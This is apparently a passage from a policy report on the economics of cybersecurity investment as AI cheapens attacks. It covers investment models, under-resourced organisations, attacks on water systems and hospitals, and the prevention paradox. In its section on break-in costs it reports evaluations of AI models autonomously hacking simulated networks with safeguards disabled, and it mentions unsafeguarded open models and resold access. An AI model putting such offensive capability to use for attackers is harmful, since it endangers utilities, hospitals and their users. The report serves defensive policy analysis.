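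Like Ebel and Mitra, Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, use a model in which one side commits first and the other responds, but they give the defender a further option. The defender of an AI system can pay to find flaws before attackers do, and can separately pay to repair break-ins faster. An attacker profits as long as a break-in lasts, so faster repair also makes attacking less attractive. The attacker gives up when the rate of discovery multiplied by the rate of repair reaches a threshold, which doubles whenever the cost of attacking halves.

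Their numerical example uses arbitrary units. As attacks get cheaper, the best strategy changes as follows:

| Cost of attacking | What the defender should add | Cost of the additions | Average time compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | Nothing, since existing defences deter attack | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | Enough discovery and repair to deter attack | 2.6 | 0 |
| 0.25 | Mostly faster repair, with a little discovery | 1.7 | 0.25 |
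| 0.125 | Faster repair only | 1.7 | 0.30 |

Spending again rises and then falls, but this time not to zero. When attacks are very cheap, the defender stops trying to prevent them all and concentrates on ending them quickly. At an attack cost of 0.125, a defender who could pay only for discovery would suffer an average compromise of 0.79 instead of 0.30, and a total cost, including losses, of 6.57 instead of 4.10.

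Deterrence is the best choice if either discovery or repair is cheap enough. Each time the cost of attacking halves, the highest discovery cost at which deterrence is still the best choice also halves, and the highest repair cost falls to a quarter of its previous level. Cheap attacks therefore make deterrence too expensive to be worthwhile, even where it remains technically possible.

The case for fast repair assumes that harm grows with the length of the break-in. This is true when an attack shuts down a hospital's computers, and backups help by shortening the outage. But if medical records have been stolen, fixing the vulnerability after an hour won't get them back.

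### When both sides have the same tools

Defenders can use AI too, so attack and defence may become cheaper together. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found that when both sides invest more, attackers often gain at first, but defenders gain once investment is high enough.

Suppose a program contains 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders search it independently with equally good tools. Attackers can use only the flaws that defenders haven't found and fixed. If each side finds 10% of the flaws, attackers have about 9 they can use. If each finds 50%, attackers have about 25. At 90% they have about 9 again, and at 99% about 1.

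The eventual fall in usable flaws depends on defenders fixing what they find. If they can fix only half of it, better searching by both sides keeps helping attackers, and usable flaws rise from 9.5 to 37.5 to 49.5 as the share of flaws each side finds rises from 10% to 50% to 90%. Fixes can lag in practice. For example, a developer noticed the PHP memory flaw two years before the team repaired it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that the optimistic result assumes companies will invest in defence, which is a fair assumption for leading technology firms but not for many others.

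Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, found that defenders were using AI to detect threats but not yet widely using it to sort and repair flaws. They expected attackers to benefit more in the short term, though the advantage might later shift towards defenders. The flaw-finding example suggests that this shift depends heavily on repairing flaws.

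Other technologies may not follow the same pattern. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe found wide variation between military technologies, with missiles probably favouring attackers. It adds that even a very good protein-prediction model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone developed with a weaker model.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that it is useful to ask whether AI favours attackers or defenders. "Balance" can refer to cost, damage, difficulty or the temptation to attack, and defenders should try to improve their position whatever the answer. It is more practical to ask which kind of defensive spending works best against an attacker who adapts.

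### Bono's arms race

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, takes up that question with a contest model, in which the chance of a breach depends on the attacker's strength relative to the defender's:

q = q₀h / [q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds)]

Here q₀ is the chance of a breach before either side uses AI, d is the defender's investment in AI, and s measures how much warning information is available to the defender's AI. The attacker's AI raises h, which makes every attack stronger (amplification). It also lowers δ, the effectiveness of the defender's AI, for instance because attackers learn to evade its detectors (erosion).

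Suppose q₀ is 20%, δ starts at 1, and the defender has invested enough to make ds equal to 4. Before the attacker uses AI, the chance of a breach is 4.8%. If the attacker's AI doubles h, the chance rises to 9.1%, and if it also halves δ, the chance rises to 14.3%. An undefended firm has no defences for AI to weaken, but doubling h still raises its risk from 20% to 33%. The defended firm remains much safer, though its defences give the attacker an extra reason to invest in AI.

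Bono then compares the extra risk from one more unit of attacking AI with the risk removed by one more unit of defensive AI. This is the arms race ratio, and a value below 1 favours the defender. Before either side has invested, it is

R₀ = pN^ρ / [δ₀s(1 + γ(N − 1))]

The six quantities are:

- p, the potency of the attacker's AI (Bono's own symbol is α)
- N, the number of attack surfaces, meaning separate places to attack, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts
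- δ₀, the initial effectiveness of the defender's AI
- s, the breadth of the defender's warning information
- γ, how far a warning on one surface helps to detect attacks on the others, from 0 to 1
- ρ, how far extra surfaces dilute the defender's capacity to process warnings, from 0 to 1

If a firm with one surface and a ratio of 0.5 grows to ten surfaces, with full dilution and no links between warnings, its ratio rises to 5. Full links bring the ratio back to 0.5, and even half-strength links bring it down to 0.91. In the model, connecting a firm's existing alarms can therefore matter more than buying better ones.

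There are three reasons for caution. Bono treats γ as given and omits the cost of raising it, which could be high in a firm with old and incompatible systems. The ratio also compares units of AI use, not dollars, so an attacker whose AI is cheap enough can still gain on the defender even when the ratio favours the defender. Finally, the ratio gets worse for the defender as the defender invests more, because the attacker has more to erode.

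### Too much of one defence and too little of another

Bono then argues that firms collectively spend too much on private defence and too little on shared intelligence. They overspend because attackers choose their targets. Suppose an attacker has time to rob only one of two identical firms of $1 million, so each has an expected loss of $500,000. If one firm spends $100,000 on visible protection, just enough to send the attacker to the other, it gains overall, but the other firm's expected loss rises by as much as its own falls. If the other firm then buys the same protection, both expected losses return to $500,000 and each firm has spent $100,000.

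Organisations underspend on warnings that come from comparing their data. If one bank sees an odd login, it may not know that the login is part of a wider attack, which would show up if fifty banks compared their records. Bono treats such warnings as a public good, which each bank has too little reason to supply.

Bono's model has only one defender, however, and Bono argues for the conclusion about many defenders without deriving it from the model. The part about overspending draws on work on network security by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, and the other part relies on standard reasoning about public goods. Both parts are plausible, but Bono does not estimate how large either error is, and it would be rash to cut private security budgets on this basis.

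Whether protection diverts attacks depends a good deal on whether attackers can see it. Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied Lojack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars, in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998). Thieves couldn't tell which cars had it, so it made stealing any car riskier. Ayres and Levitt estimated that the owners who paid for it received less than 10% of the benefit to society. Offline backups may work similarly. If extortionists can't tell which hospitals have them, each hospital that buys them makes attacking any hospital a little less profitable.

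Diversion also requires an attacker who has to choose between firms. If AI makes attacks cheap enough to rob both, one firm's protection no longer harms the other, and the reason to expect overspending largely disappears. Cheap attacks may therefore make underinvestment the more common problem, although skilled criminals have limited time and must still choose among the hardest and most valuable targets.

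Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model diversion within a single firm, where an attacker divides a fixed amount of effort between attacks the firm can detect and attacks it can't. The undetectable attacks do irreversible harm. As spending on detection rises in their example, the share of effort going into undetectable attacks rises from 14% to 99.8%, and the harm from those attacks rises from 0.15 to 0.40 units. They conclude that detection increases the worst risks. But total harm falls from about 1.08 to 0.40 units, so detection would do more harm than good only if a unit of irreversible harm counted nearly four times as much as a unit of ordinary harm. This could be true of a payment system, but it needs evidence.

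### A proof of underinvestment

Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity, model financial firms in which a compromise can spread from one to another. Each firm chooses how much to spend on prevention, for example by removing an AI agent's power to make large payments. Prevention protects the firm and every other firm that an intruder could reach from it, directly or through others. Each firm considers only its own risk, so it underinvests by an amount proportional to that reach.

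In a simulation of 200 firms, each able to infect six others on average, one unit of prevention removed about two and a half times as much risk from other firms as from the firm that paid for it. The best amount of prevention for the group was roughly three and a half times what the firms chose. Requiring each firm to provide at least its share of that amount reduced expected harm by 39.1%, before counting the cost of the extra prevention.

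Nagaraj and Lee assume that each firm's risk is a simple sum of the prevention every firm has left undone, so a firm's best choice is the same whatever its neighbours do. Talking to each other therefore wouldn't persuade firms to invest more, although it could have persuaded both managers in the earlier example of two linked networks. The remedies are to cut the links between firms or to require more prevention, particularly from the firms with the greatest reach.

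### Which assumptions matter, and how to test them

These models give different advice because they start from different assumptions, most of which nobody has measured well.

| Model | Result | What it depends on | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and Loeb | Spending may rise or stop as attacks improve | How fast each dollar reduces risk | Security spending and breaches at similar firms over time |
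| Ebel and Mitra | Pay for deterrence, or perhaps for very little | Attackers know their odds and stop when attempts don't pay | Attackers' costs, earnings and numbers of attempts |
| Majumdar and Chavan | Cheap attacks favour fast repair | Harm grows with the length of a break-in | Times to discovery and repair, and losses by hour |
| Bono | Too much private defence, too little sharing | Attackers choose between targets, and warnings help other firms | Attacks on nearby firms after one firm improves its defences, and trials of shared warnings |
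| Nagaraj and Lee | Too little prevention | Compromises spread along known links | Maps of links between firms and records of how intrusions spread |

The disagreement between Bono and Nagaraj and Lee about whether a firm's protection hurts or helps its neighbours is the most important for policy. Researchers could test this by tracking attacks on other firms after one firm improves its security. A rise in attacks on its competitors would show that the protection diverts attackers, while a fall in intrusions at its suppliers and customers would show that it stops intrusions from spreading. One firm could easily do both, with a visible login system that sends criminals elsewhere and internal barriers that stop an intruder from reaching its partners. A government would then have good reason to subsidise the barriers but little reason to subsidise the login system.

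Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, wanted to allow for attacks that become more damaging as well as more frequent during a burst. They kept frequency and damage separate, partly because there was too little public data on cyber losses. They still found that a firm does significantly better if it raises its spending when attacks begin to cluster than if it keeps to a fixed plan. Bursts can develop quickly, as when millions of attempts followed the PHP announcement within hours. An annual security budget is badly suited to that speed, and a firm that waits for a burst before hiring will probably be too late.

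The effect of AI on attackers' costs is easier to measure, because testers can create the attacks themselves. They could give AI agents a fixed budget to break into copies of a company's network, then add one protection at a time and record the cost of each successful break-in. The results would show how much risk each dollar of protection removes and how expensive an attack must become before an attacker gives up. They would not show what a breach costs the company's customers, which is the figure a government most needs to judge how far the company's security spending falls short.

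## Organisations that cannot afford adequate defence

A small town's water utility may have no money to spend on protection and nobody who would know what to buy. The models so far leave out this case because they assume that an organisation can buy any protection worth its price. In 2011 Wendy Nather, an industry analyst who had earlier run security for Texas's education agency, coined the term "security poverty line" for the level below which an organisation lacks the means to defend itself adequately. Many people now call it the cyber poverty line.

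*Buying down risk* (Herr, Morgus and colleagues, 2022) divides what an organisation needs to defend itself into money, expertise, capability and influence. Expertise is knowing what to do, and capability is being able to do it. An engineer may know that a pump controller needs an update but be unable to get one because the controller is 30 years old and its maker is out of business. Influence is the power to make a supplier act. A national bank can threaten to leave a software company that won't fix a flaw, while a county hospital probably can't.

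An organisation with a large budget can still lack expertise or influence. Herr and colleagues cite a 2019 US Senate report that found eight federal agencies badly underinvesting in security. They add that big firms keep hiring the best security staff away from small firms and local governments.

### Where to draw the line

There is no agreed count of organisations that cannot afford adequate defence. In 2019, 36% of small and medium-sized firms in a UK survey by Duo Security placed themselves in this group, according to Herr and colleagues. Kaiser Permanente, a US healthcare company, estimated in 2017 that this group included up to 75% of the healthcare industry. Healthcare organisations may be worse off than smaller UK firms, or the two figures may rest on different definitions of "adequate".

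A better measure could work like the official US poverty line, which Mollie Orshansky worked out in the 1960s from the cost of a minimal diet. It would start from the cost of a minimal set of protections, such as working backups, prompt updates and a second check at login. An organisation would fall below the line if it could not pay for the set without cutting an essential service. Herr and colleagues want NIST to draw up minimum standards of this kind for organisations of different sizes.

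Suppose the same set of security measures costs $60,000 a year for a town of 2,000 people and $2 million a year for a city of 200,000. The town pays $30 per resident and the city pays $10, because both need someone to run the backups and the town has fewer people to share the salary. Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute think tank, reports that security tools cost three to five times as much per person in small communities.

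Such a measure would leave out influence, which has no price. It would also need regular updating, because a town can fall below the line when attackers improve, even if its budget stays the same. And being below the line doesn't prove underprovision, because the defences may cost more than the losses they would prevent.

### Why criminals left weak targets alone

Many badly defended organisations have gone years without a serious attack because attacking them didn't pay. Suppose a break-in at a small clinic brings a criminal $2,000 on average. If it takes $5,000 of skilled labour, a criminal has no financial reason to attempt it. If the cost falls to $200, the criminal makes $1,800, even though the clinic's security hasn't changed.

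The criminal also has to find the clinics that will pay. Perhaps one in ten pays a $20,000 ransom and the rest nothing. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research analysed this problem in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012). Scam emails cost almost nothing to send, but each reply takes work to handle, and that work is wasted if the person becomes suspicious before paying. An absurd story puts off suspicious people before they reply.

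In a simplified version of Herley's model, attacking everybody pays only if

d × V > C

where d is the share of targets that would pay, V is what each of them pays, and C is the cost of one attempt. With V at $20,000, an attempt costing $5,000 is worthwhile only if more than 25% of clinics would pay. At $200, 1% is enough. Herley found that when good targets are rare and hard to recognise, a tenfold drop in how common they are can cut the number of victims a thousandfold. Many vulnerable people therefore escape, and AI could remove this protection in two ways. It makes attempts cheaper, and it can read public accounts and news reports to guess who would pay.

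Small organisations were never entirely safe from attack. Herr and colleagues cite Verizon data in which 46% of attacks in 2021 hit small and medium-sized firms. Nearly all firms are that size, however, so a typical small firm still faced far fewer attacks than a typical large one. They also repeat a popular claim that 60% of small firms that are attacked go out of business within six months. This claim deserves no weight, because the National Cybersecurity Alliance, which is usually credited with the figure, has disowned it.

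### Trailing-edge organisations

Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that profitable attacks often didn't happen because there were too few skilled criminals to exploit all the vulnerable companies. Many people with the right skills preferred a well-paid legal job, and some feared arrest. AI weakens each of these limits because it can do much of the work, coach beginners, and write new code that gives investigators fewer clues about who is behind an attack.

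Attackers' real reason for holding back may have been to avoid provoking governments, in which case cheap attacks would change less. Murphy and Stone reply that restraint becomes harder to coordinate as more people can attack. Attackers also misjudge the damage they will do. The hackers who hit the Colonial Pipeline in 2021 said afterwards that they hadn't meant to cause fuel shortages.

Murphy and Stone are most worried about what they call trailing-edge organisations, which run old software, have few security staff and are slow to install security updates. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication (a second check at login), and 19% had trained staff in security during the past year. The first figure probably exaggerates the problem, because most British businesses are tiny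 and some of their computers update automatically without any policy, but the low use of two-factor authentication is harder to excuse.

An organisation can have money and still be on the trailing edge. Equifax, a large credit-reporting company, had a security executive, regular audits and a budget. An audit years before its 2017 breach found eight weaknesses in how it applied patches, and the company didn't fix them in time. When the US government warned it about a serious flaw that March, staff began patching at once but missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application in May and went unnoticed for 76 days, stealing records on about 148 million Americans.

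Equifax and a county hospital can leave the same kind of server unpatched, but they need different remedies. A grant would pay Equifax for work it could already afford, while letting patients sue a hospital with no spare money may only make the hospital poorer. Murphy and Stone therefore propose allowing lawsuits over careless data losses, backed by a legal minimum standard of care, mainly to influence larger firms. For small firms, they propose subsidised security audits and services.

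They also warn against waiting for an attack before spending on defence. If many organisations are attacked at once, they will compete for the same few specialists, and a small town is likely to be outbid.

### What a break-in costs now

The best recent evidence on the cost of an attack is AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run without human help, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a median cost of $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. No model had completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and that the fastest took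 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The $168 covers only running the model, and a criminal would still have to collect a ransom and launder it.

Even if security staff and alarms stopped nine attempts in ten, each successful break-in would cost about $1,680 in computing, still less than the $2,000 that the clinic in the example is worth to an attacker. A real clinic would probably also be easier to break into than Zero Energy.

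OpenAI's safeguards won't keep this ability scarce for long if open-weight models catch up. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best of them four to seven months behind the leading closed models. If that gap holds, criminals could download something comparable to the Astra models in 2027. AISI cautioned that earlier gaps don't predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in capability.

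Open models can also be much cheaper. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model released about five months later, cost 28 cents, counting only tasks that both solved every time. A run of a longer simulated attack cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek, but DeepSeek didn't get as far, so this comparison is weaker evidence of what a successful attack costs.

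Criminals have been slower to use these tools than the tests might suggest. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In November, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said attackers' costs had fallen, largely because hacking software was widely available and could run on cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Some of the rise may come from investigators getting better at recognising when AI is involved.

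Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, blamed weaknesses "tolerated for far too long". NCSC's *Cyber chief* traces British organisations' exposure to buying "tech on the cheap". For many of them, buying cheaply was reasonable while attackers were scarce, but they can't replace the equipment as quickly as attackers can adopt a new AI model.

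### Water systems, schools and hospitals

On 26 and 27 July 2026, a coordinated cyberattack hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. The state reportedly knew of no city asking residents to change how they used water (Vicens, 2026, *Minnesota IT officials disclose ‘coordinated cyberattack’*). The attacks reached six other states and led to an FBI alert, according to Shea (2026, *Minnesota water systems hit in cyberattacks said to reach seven states*). Michigan reported attacks on nine systems, and an official said all nine were operating safely (Scripps News, 2026, *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks*).

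The culprit behind the attacks on Minnesota water systems was still unknown when WPLG's *Cyberattacks on Minnesota water systems investigated as officials warn about Iranian hackers* (2026) appeared on 30 July. Vicens noted that the attacks resembled earlier ones that officials had attributed to hackers affiliated with Iran. Those earlier attacks didn't depend on today's AI, so the Minnesota attacks are weak evidence that AI has made small utilities worth attacking. By September, though, Shea's *As AI spreads, Midwest's summer cyberattacks may be just the beginning* (2026) described attackers who used AI to speed up campaigns against cash-strapped communities across the Midwest.

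Being unprofitable to attack gives a water utility little protection against a hostile government, which wants disruption or fear and may spend $5,000 attacking a town that could never pay a ransom. Cheaper attacks still matter, because they let the government attack more towns at once on the same budget.

Schools are also common targets. *School districts face escalating cyber threat* (Shea, 2026) reports that after an attack on a school system in June, rating agencies warned that cyberattacks were a growing risk to districts that borrow money.

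Hospitals provide the clearest measurements of harm to outsiders. In *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (2023), Christian Dameff and colleagues studied two emergency departments near a San Diego health system that was hit by ransomware in 2021. Neither department was attacked, but their ambulance arrivals rose by 35% and the number of patients who left without being seen more than doubled. They had no say in the health system's security budget. In rural areas there may be no other hospital nearby to take the patients. St Margaret's Health in Spring Valley, Illinois, closed in 2023, partly blaming a 2021 ransomware attack that had stopped it billing insurers for months.

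A small firm's weak security can also harm larger firms. Herr and colleagues describe how hackers reached the cash registers of Target, the US retailer, through a small heating and air-conditioning contractor and stole card details from millions of customers. A dollar spent on the contractor's security might have protected Target more than another dollar spent on Target's own security.

### How far the help reaches

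The largest US programme for these organisations has been the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, which Congress created in 2021 with $1 billion over four years. The United States has roughly 90,000 local governments, so an equal split would have given each about $2,800 a year, which might pay for a few tools but is far less than a salary. The original funding covered fiscal years 2022 to 2025, and Congress must approve more for any later years.

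The programme's rules also work against the poorest applicants. Recipients had to cover a share of the cost, which rose from 10% in the first year to 40% in the fourth. At 40%, the town with the $60,000 set of protections needs $24,000 of its own or its state's money. If the grant works by reimbursement, someone has to pay the full $60,000 up front. According to Aspen Digital, small towns lack the cash to do this and often the staff to write a competitive application. Defenders of matching argue that it proves a town is serious, and it probably does discourage waste, but it does so by screening out the towns that the grants are meant to help.

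With federal support, the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) gave state and local governments free warnings and monitoring, so one team could serve thousands of bodies that couldn't hire their own. The federal agreement behind this ended on 30 September 2025, and the centre moved to paid membership, like the banks' information-sharing club. The members with the least money are the most likely to drop out. When they do, the centre can no longer see attacks on them, which makes its warnings a little worse for everyone else.

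AI developers offer help on a smaller scale. In June 2026, Anthropic invited states and other public agencies into a cyber-defence group of at most 100 members, and offered states $100,000 each in credits to test Mythos, according to GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026). Even if all 100 members received the full amount, the credits would total $10 million. Credits suit a state that writes its own software, but a village that buys its billing system from a supplier can't search the code for flaws or repair it. The village would gain more if the supplier had the credits.

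Volunteers can provide some of the defence that these organisations cannot afford. A project that grew out of the DEF CON hacker conference began by sending experts to a handful of small water utilities in four states. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, so visits alone won't reach most of them.

Written advice can spread further. In September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, began a 100-day "sprint" for operators of water, power and emergency care who are short of security resources. Ellis (2026), in *Fragile Foundations*, reports that about 100 people joined the opening call and that the organisers asked for one or two hours a week. If all of them gave an hour and a half a week for 14 weeks, they would contribute 2,100 hours, about a year of full-time work for one person. The results, due on 10 December, include practical guidance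 and a map of the biggest risks. Published guidance is a public good, so this work could benefit many operators, provided that somebody at each one has time to read the guidance and act on it.

Two other approaches need less from small organisations. Herr and colleagues want big suppliers to give every customer the most secure version of their products at no extra charge, or at least to cover the cost for small customers. A supplier that switches on a protection by default does the work once for thousands of towns. Neighbouring utilities can also share an engineer, who would bring expertise that a grant for software doesn't provide. In a hypothetical case, if the engineer cost $150,000 a year and looked after 20 utilities, each would pay $7,500.

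### Are the basics enough?

Many security experts think small organisations worry too much about advanced AI. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* quotes Phil Venables, a former Google Cloud security chief, who said companies could already find plenty of flaws with cheaper models. Aisle, a security firm that combines several models, found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in the popular program Curl, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview found one. Morgan Adamski of the consultancy PwC advised companies to focus on fundamentals such as controlling access to data and managing known vulnerabilities.

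Real attacks mostly support this view. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses exploited in the recent AI-assisted attacks were new. When hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a Pennsylvania water authority in 2023, US officials pointed to poor password security and a device exposed to the internet. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware did more than $4 billion of damage through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. For now, a town with $10,000 for cybersecurity should probably spend it on updates, passwords and backups before buying access to a leading AI model.

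But even basic security work needs staff. Aspen Digital reports that security jobs in rural areas take 70% longer to fill than other computing jobs, and describes schools where the technology coordinator also teaches physical education. Equifax had far more staff and still missed a server. Ellis warns that a routine scan for vulnerable devices can permanently disable an old controller in a water plant. Advice to patch faster does not help an operator whose supplier has closed.

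Zero Energy also had much more than basic defences, and the Astra models still got in. It had no active defenders, so it is a poor guide to how a well-staffed bank would fare, but a fairly good guide for a small utility with nobody watching the network at night. Once models like these are cheap and free of safeguards, such a utility should expect some break-ins and prepare to keep operating during them.

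Josh Corman, who developed the sprint, argues that most fixes for now will come from engineering. As Ellis describes it, a facility that can't afford to protect a system may do better to disconnect it, or at least to practise a day without the internet. A water operator who can run the pumps by hand has some protection whichever AI model an attacker uses, at little cost beyond staff time. A hospital has fewer ways to work offline because its records, scanners and payments all depend on the network.

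## Why governments neglect prevention: invisible success and short electoral terms

A town that trains its water operators to run the pumps by hand may never learn whether the training was worth the money. If no attack comes, or if one comes and the water keeps flowing, residents notice nothing unusual. A national government could pay for the training in towns that can't afford it, and would have good reason to, because the training also benefits people outside those towns. But the politicians who approve the spending would find it hard to win votes for preventing a disruption that voters never experienced.

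### Two meanings of the prevention paradox

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose (1985), in *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations*, used the term "prevention paradox" for a different problem. A measure can do a population a great deal of good and still offer "little to each participating individual". Suppose a vaccine halves a yearly risk of death from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. In a country of 10 million people it saves 1,000 lives a year, but any one person has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being among them. Similarly, a second check at login annoys all of a bank's customers but saves very few of them from fraud in a given year.

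Most people now use the term to mean that successful prevention leaves nothing to see and so looks wasted. *COVID-19 – An Opportunity to Redesign Health Policy Thinking* (2020), for example, applies Rose's term to lockdowns, whose hidden benefits people undervalued or resented. Rose also wrote that success in preventive medicine "is marked by a non-event", which helps to explain why doctors lose heart, but he didn't call this problem the paradox.

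The two problems need different remedies. In Rose's prevention paradox, a measure benefits the population greatly but each participant only a little. Even people who understand this may still have little reason to take part, so a government may have to require the measure or make it effortless. When successful prevention looks like waste, people lack evidence of what would have happened without it, and better evidence could change their minds.

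A period without disasters provides very little evidence about whether a prevention programme works. If a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year without the programme, there is an 82% chance of ten disaster-free years in a row without it. After ten such years, a critic who calls the programme a waste and an official who calls it a triumph both have almost no support.

### The year 2000 problem

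Early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might mistake 2000 for 1900. In the late 1990s governments and companies paid to find and repair the affected systems. John Koskinen, who led the US government's preparations, put the worldwide cost at $200 billion, half of it in the United States, according to Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (1999). *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2001) gives an estimate of $500 billion.

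The Y2K bug caused very few problems. Quiggin (2004) recalls in *The Y2K scare* that the worst failure reported from Australia and New Zealand in the first hour was a bus ticket machine that printed the wrong date. Some errors were more serious, such as when a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

People who had paid for repairs concluded that the repairs had worked. The best test is to look at places that spent little. Experts had expected many unrepaired computers to fail, so a January without major failures in an unprepared country is much stronger evidence that the threat was overstated than a year without disaster when the predicted risk was only 2%.

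Quiggin, an economist who had doubted the danger beforehand, notes that Italy and Eastern Europe had no serious trouble, although Italy's official coordinating body did not meet until February 1999 and Eastern Europe mostly ignored the problem. The consultancy Gartner had predicted that 35% of failures would come during 1999, when many organisations began their 2000 financial year, but nobody reported the failure of a critical system. Quiggin concludes that most of the money was wasted, and that outside a few critical systems it would have been cheaper to wait and repair whatever broke.

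One defense of the spending, made in *Y2K aftermath* (CFO, 2000), is that low-spending countries depended less on technology. This is plausible for very poor countries, but Quiggin calls it absurd for Italy and adds that countries with older machines should have had more trouble.

A better reply is that Italy did more than its critics thought. According to Umpleby, multinational companies had been working with Italian utilities for some time without telling the government. When the government's coordinator contacted the utilities, they said the problem was already fixed. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* reports that the £1.6 million Italy had supposedly spent covered only the running costs of its coordinating office.

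Countries that started late also benefited from other people's work. Umpleby notes that firms that began early published lists of vulnerable equipment, so latecomers could go straight to the faulty items. Software makers also sent their patches all over the world, and The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* credits this with protecting people who hadn't prepared. Quiggin asks why, in that case, Australia didn't copy the latecomers. One more country probably could have waited, but if every country had, there would have been no patches to use. So Italy's smooth start to 2000 suggests that the last billions spent in Australia achieved little, but it doesn't show that the first billions spent worldwide were wasted.

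Repairs to banks and power grids were probably worth their cost, while much of the checking of minor equipment probably wasn't. We can't be more exact because hardly anyone evaluated the work afterwards. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion and then published a 17-page report that didn't compare costs and benefits.

Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) reports that Stephen Horn, who chaired a House subcommittee on Y2K, took private companies' spending as proof that federal agencies hadn't wasted their money, since company boards wouldn't permit waste. Quiggin explains why companies might have overspent too. A manager who proposed waiting would get modest credit for saving money but could face blame, and perhaps a lawsuit, if anything failed. A manager who overspent could always say that the spending had worked. Because nobody can see what prevention achieved,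 useful spending can look wasted, but useless spending can also continue.

The year 2000 problem also had a known date and a cause that any juror could understand. Few harms from AI have either, so officials who ignore them are less likely to be blamed.

### What voters reward

The best-known evidence that voters neglect prevention is Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009). They combined records of disaster damage, federal spending and presidential votes for almost all of the 3,141 US counties in the five elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time, allowing for the national swing in each election, to test whether the president's party did better where it had spent more on disaster relief, such as payments for lost crops, or on preparedness, such as flood control.

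Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the vote share of the president's party by about 0.77 percentage points, or about one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, even when projects began and ended within one presidential term.

Healy and Malhotra found that relief spending won votes only when it was paid to individuals, not when it went to shared needs such as clearing debris. Voters' apparent preference for relief over prevention may therefore be partly a preference for direct payments. Healy and Malhotra couldn't test whether payments to individuals for preparedness would also win votes, because only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals.

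Federal spending followed these incentives. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. It spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief in the three years before the 1988 election, but this had fallen to 5 cents by the 2004 election. Malhotra later suggested in Good Authority, a political science publication, that the same incentives explained why the United States was poorly equipped for a pandemic.

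### Where the $15 comes from

Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparedness prevents about $15 of damage. They reached the figure in four steps:

- When preparedness spending rose by 1% over two election cycles, damage in the next cycle fell by about 0.105%. (A cycle here means the three years before a presidential election.)
- Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so a fall of 0.105% is worth about $49.4 million.
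- One per cent of two cycles' preparedness spending was $6.7 million. Dividing $49.4 million by $6.7 million gives $7.37 saved per dollar in a single cycle.
- A flood wall keeps working, but they assumed that protection wears out by 6% a year and that money loses 4% of its value for each year of waiting. Over a four-year term, these two assumptions together shrink the saving by about a third. The dollar therefore saves about $5.00 in the first term, $3.39 in the second, $2.30 in the third and so on, for a total of roughly $15.

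The 95% range around the 0.105% estimate puts the total between about $3 and $27, without accounting for uncertainty in the 6% and 4% figures. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* gives a range of $4 to $15 for experts' estimates.

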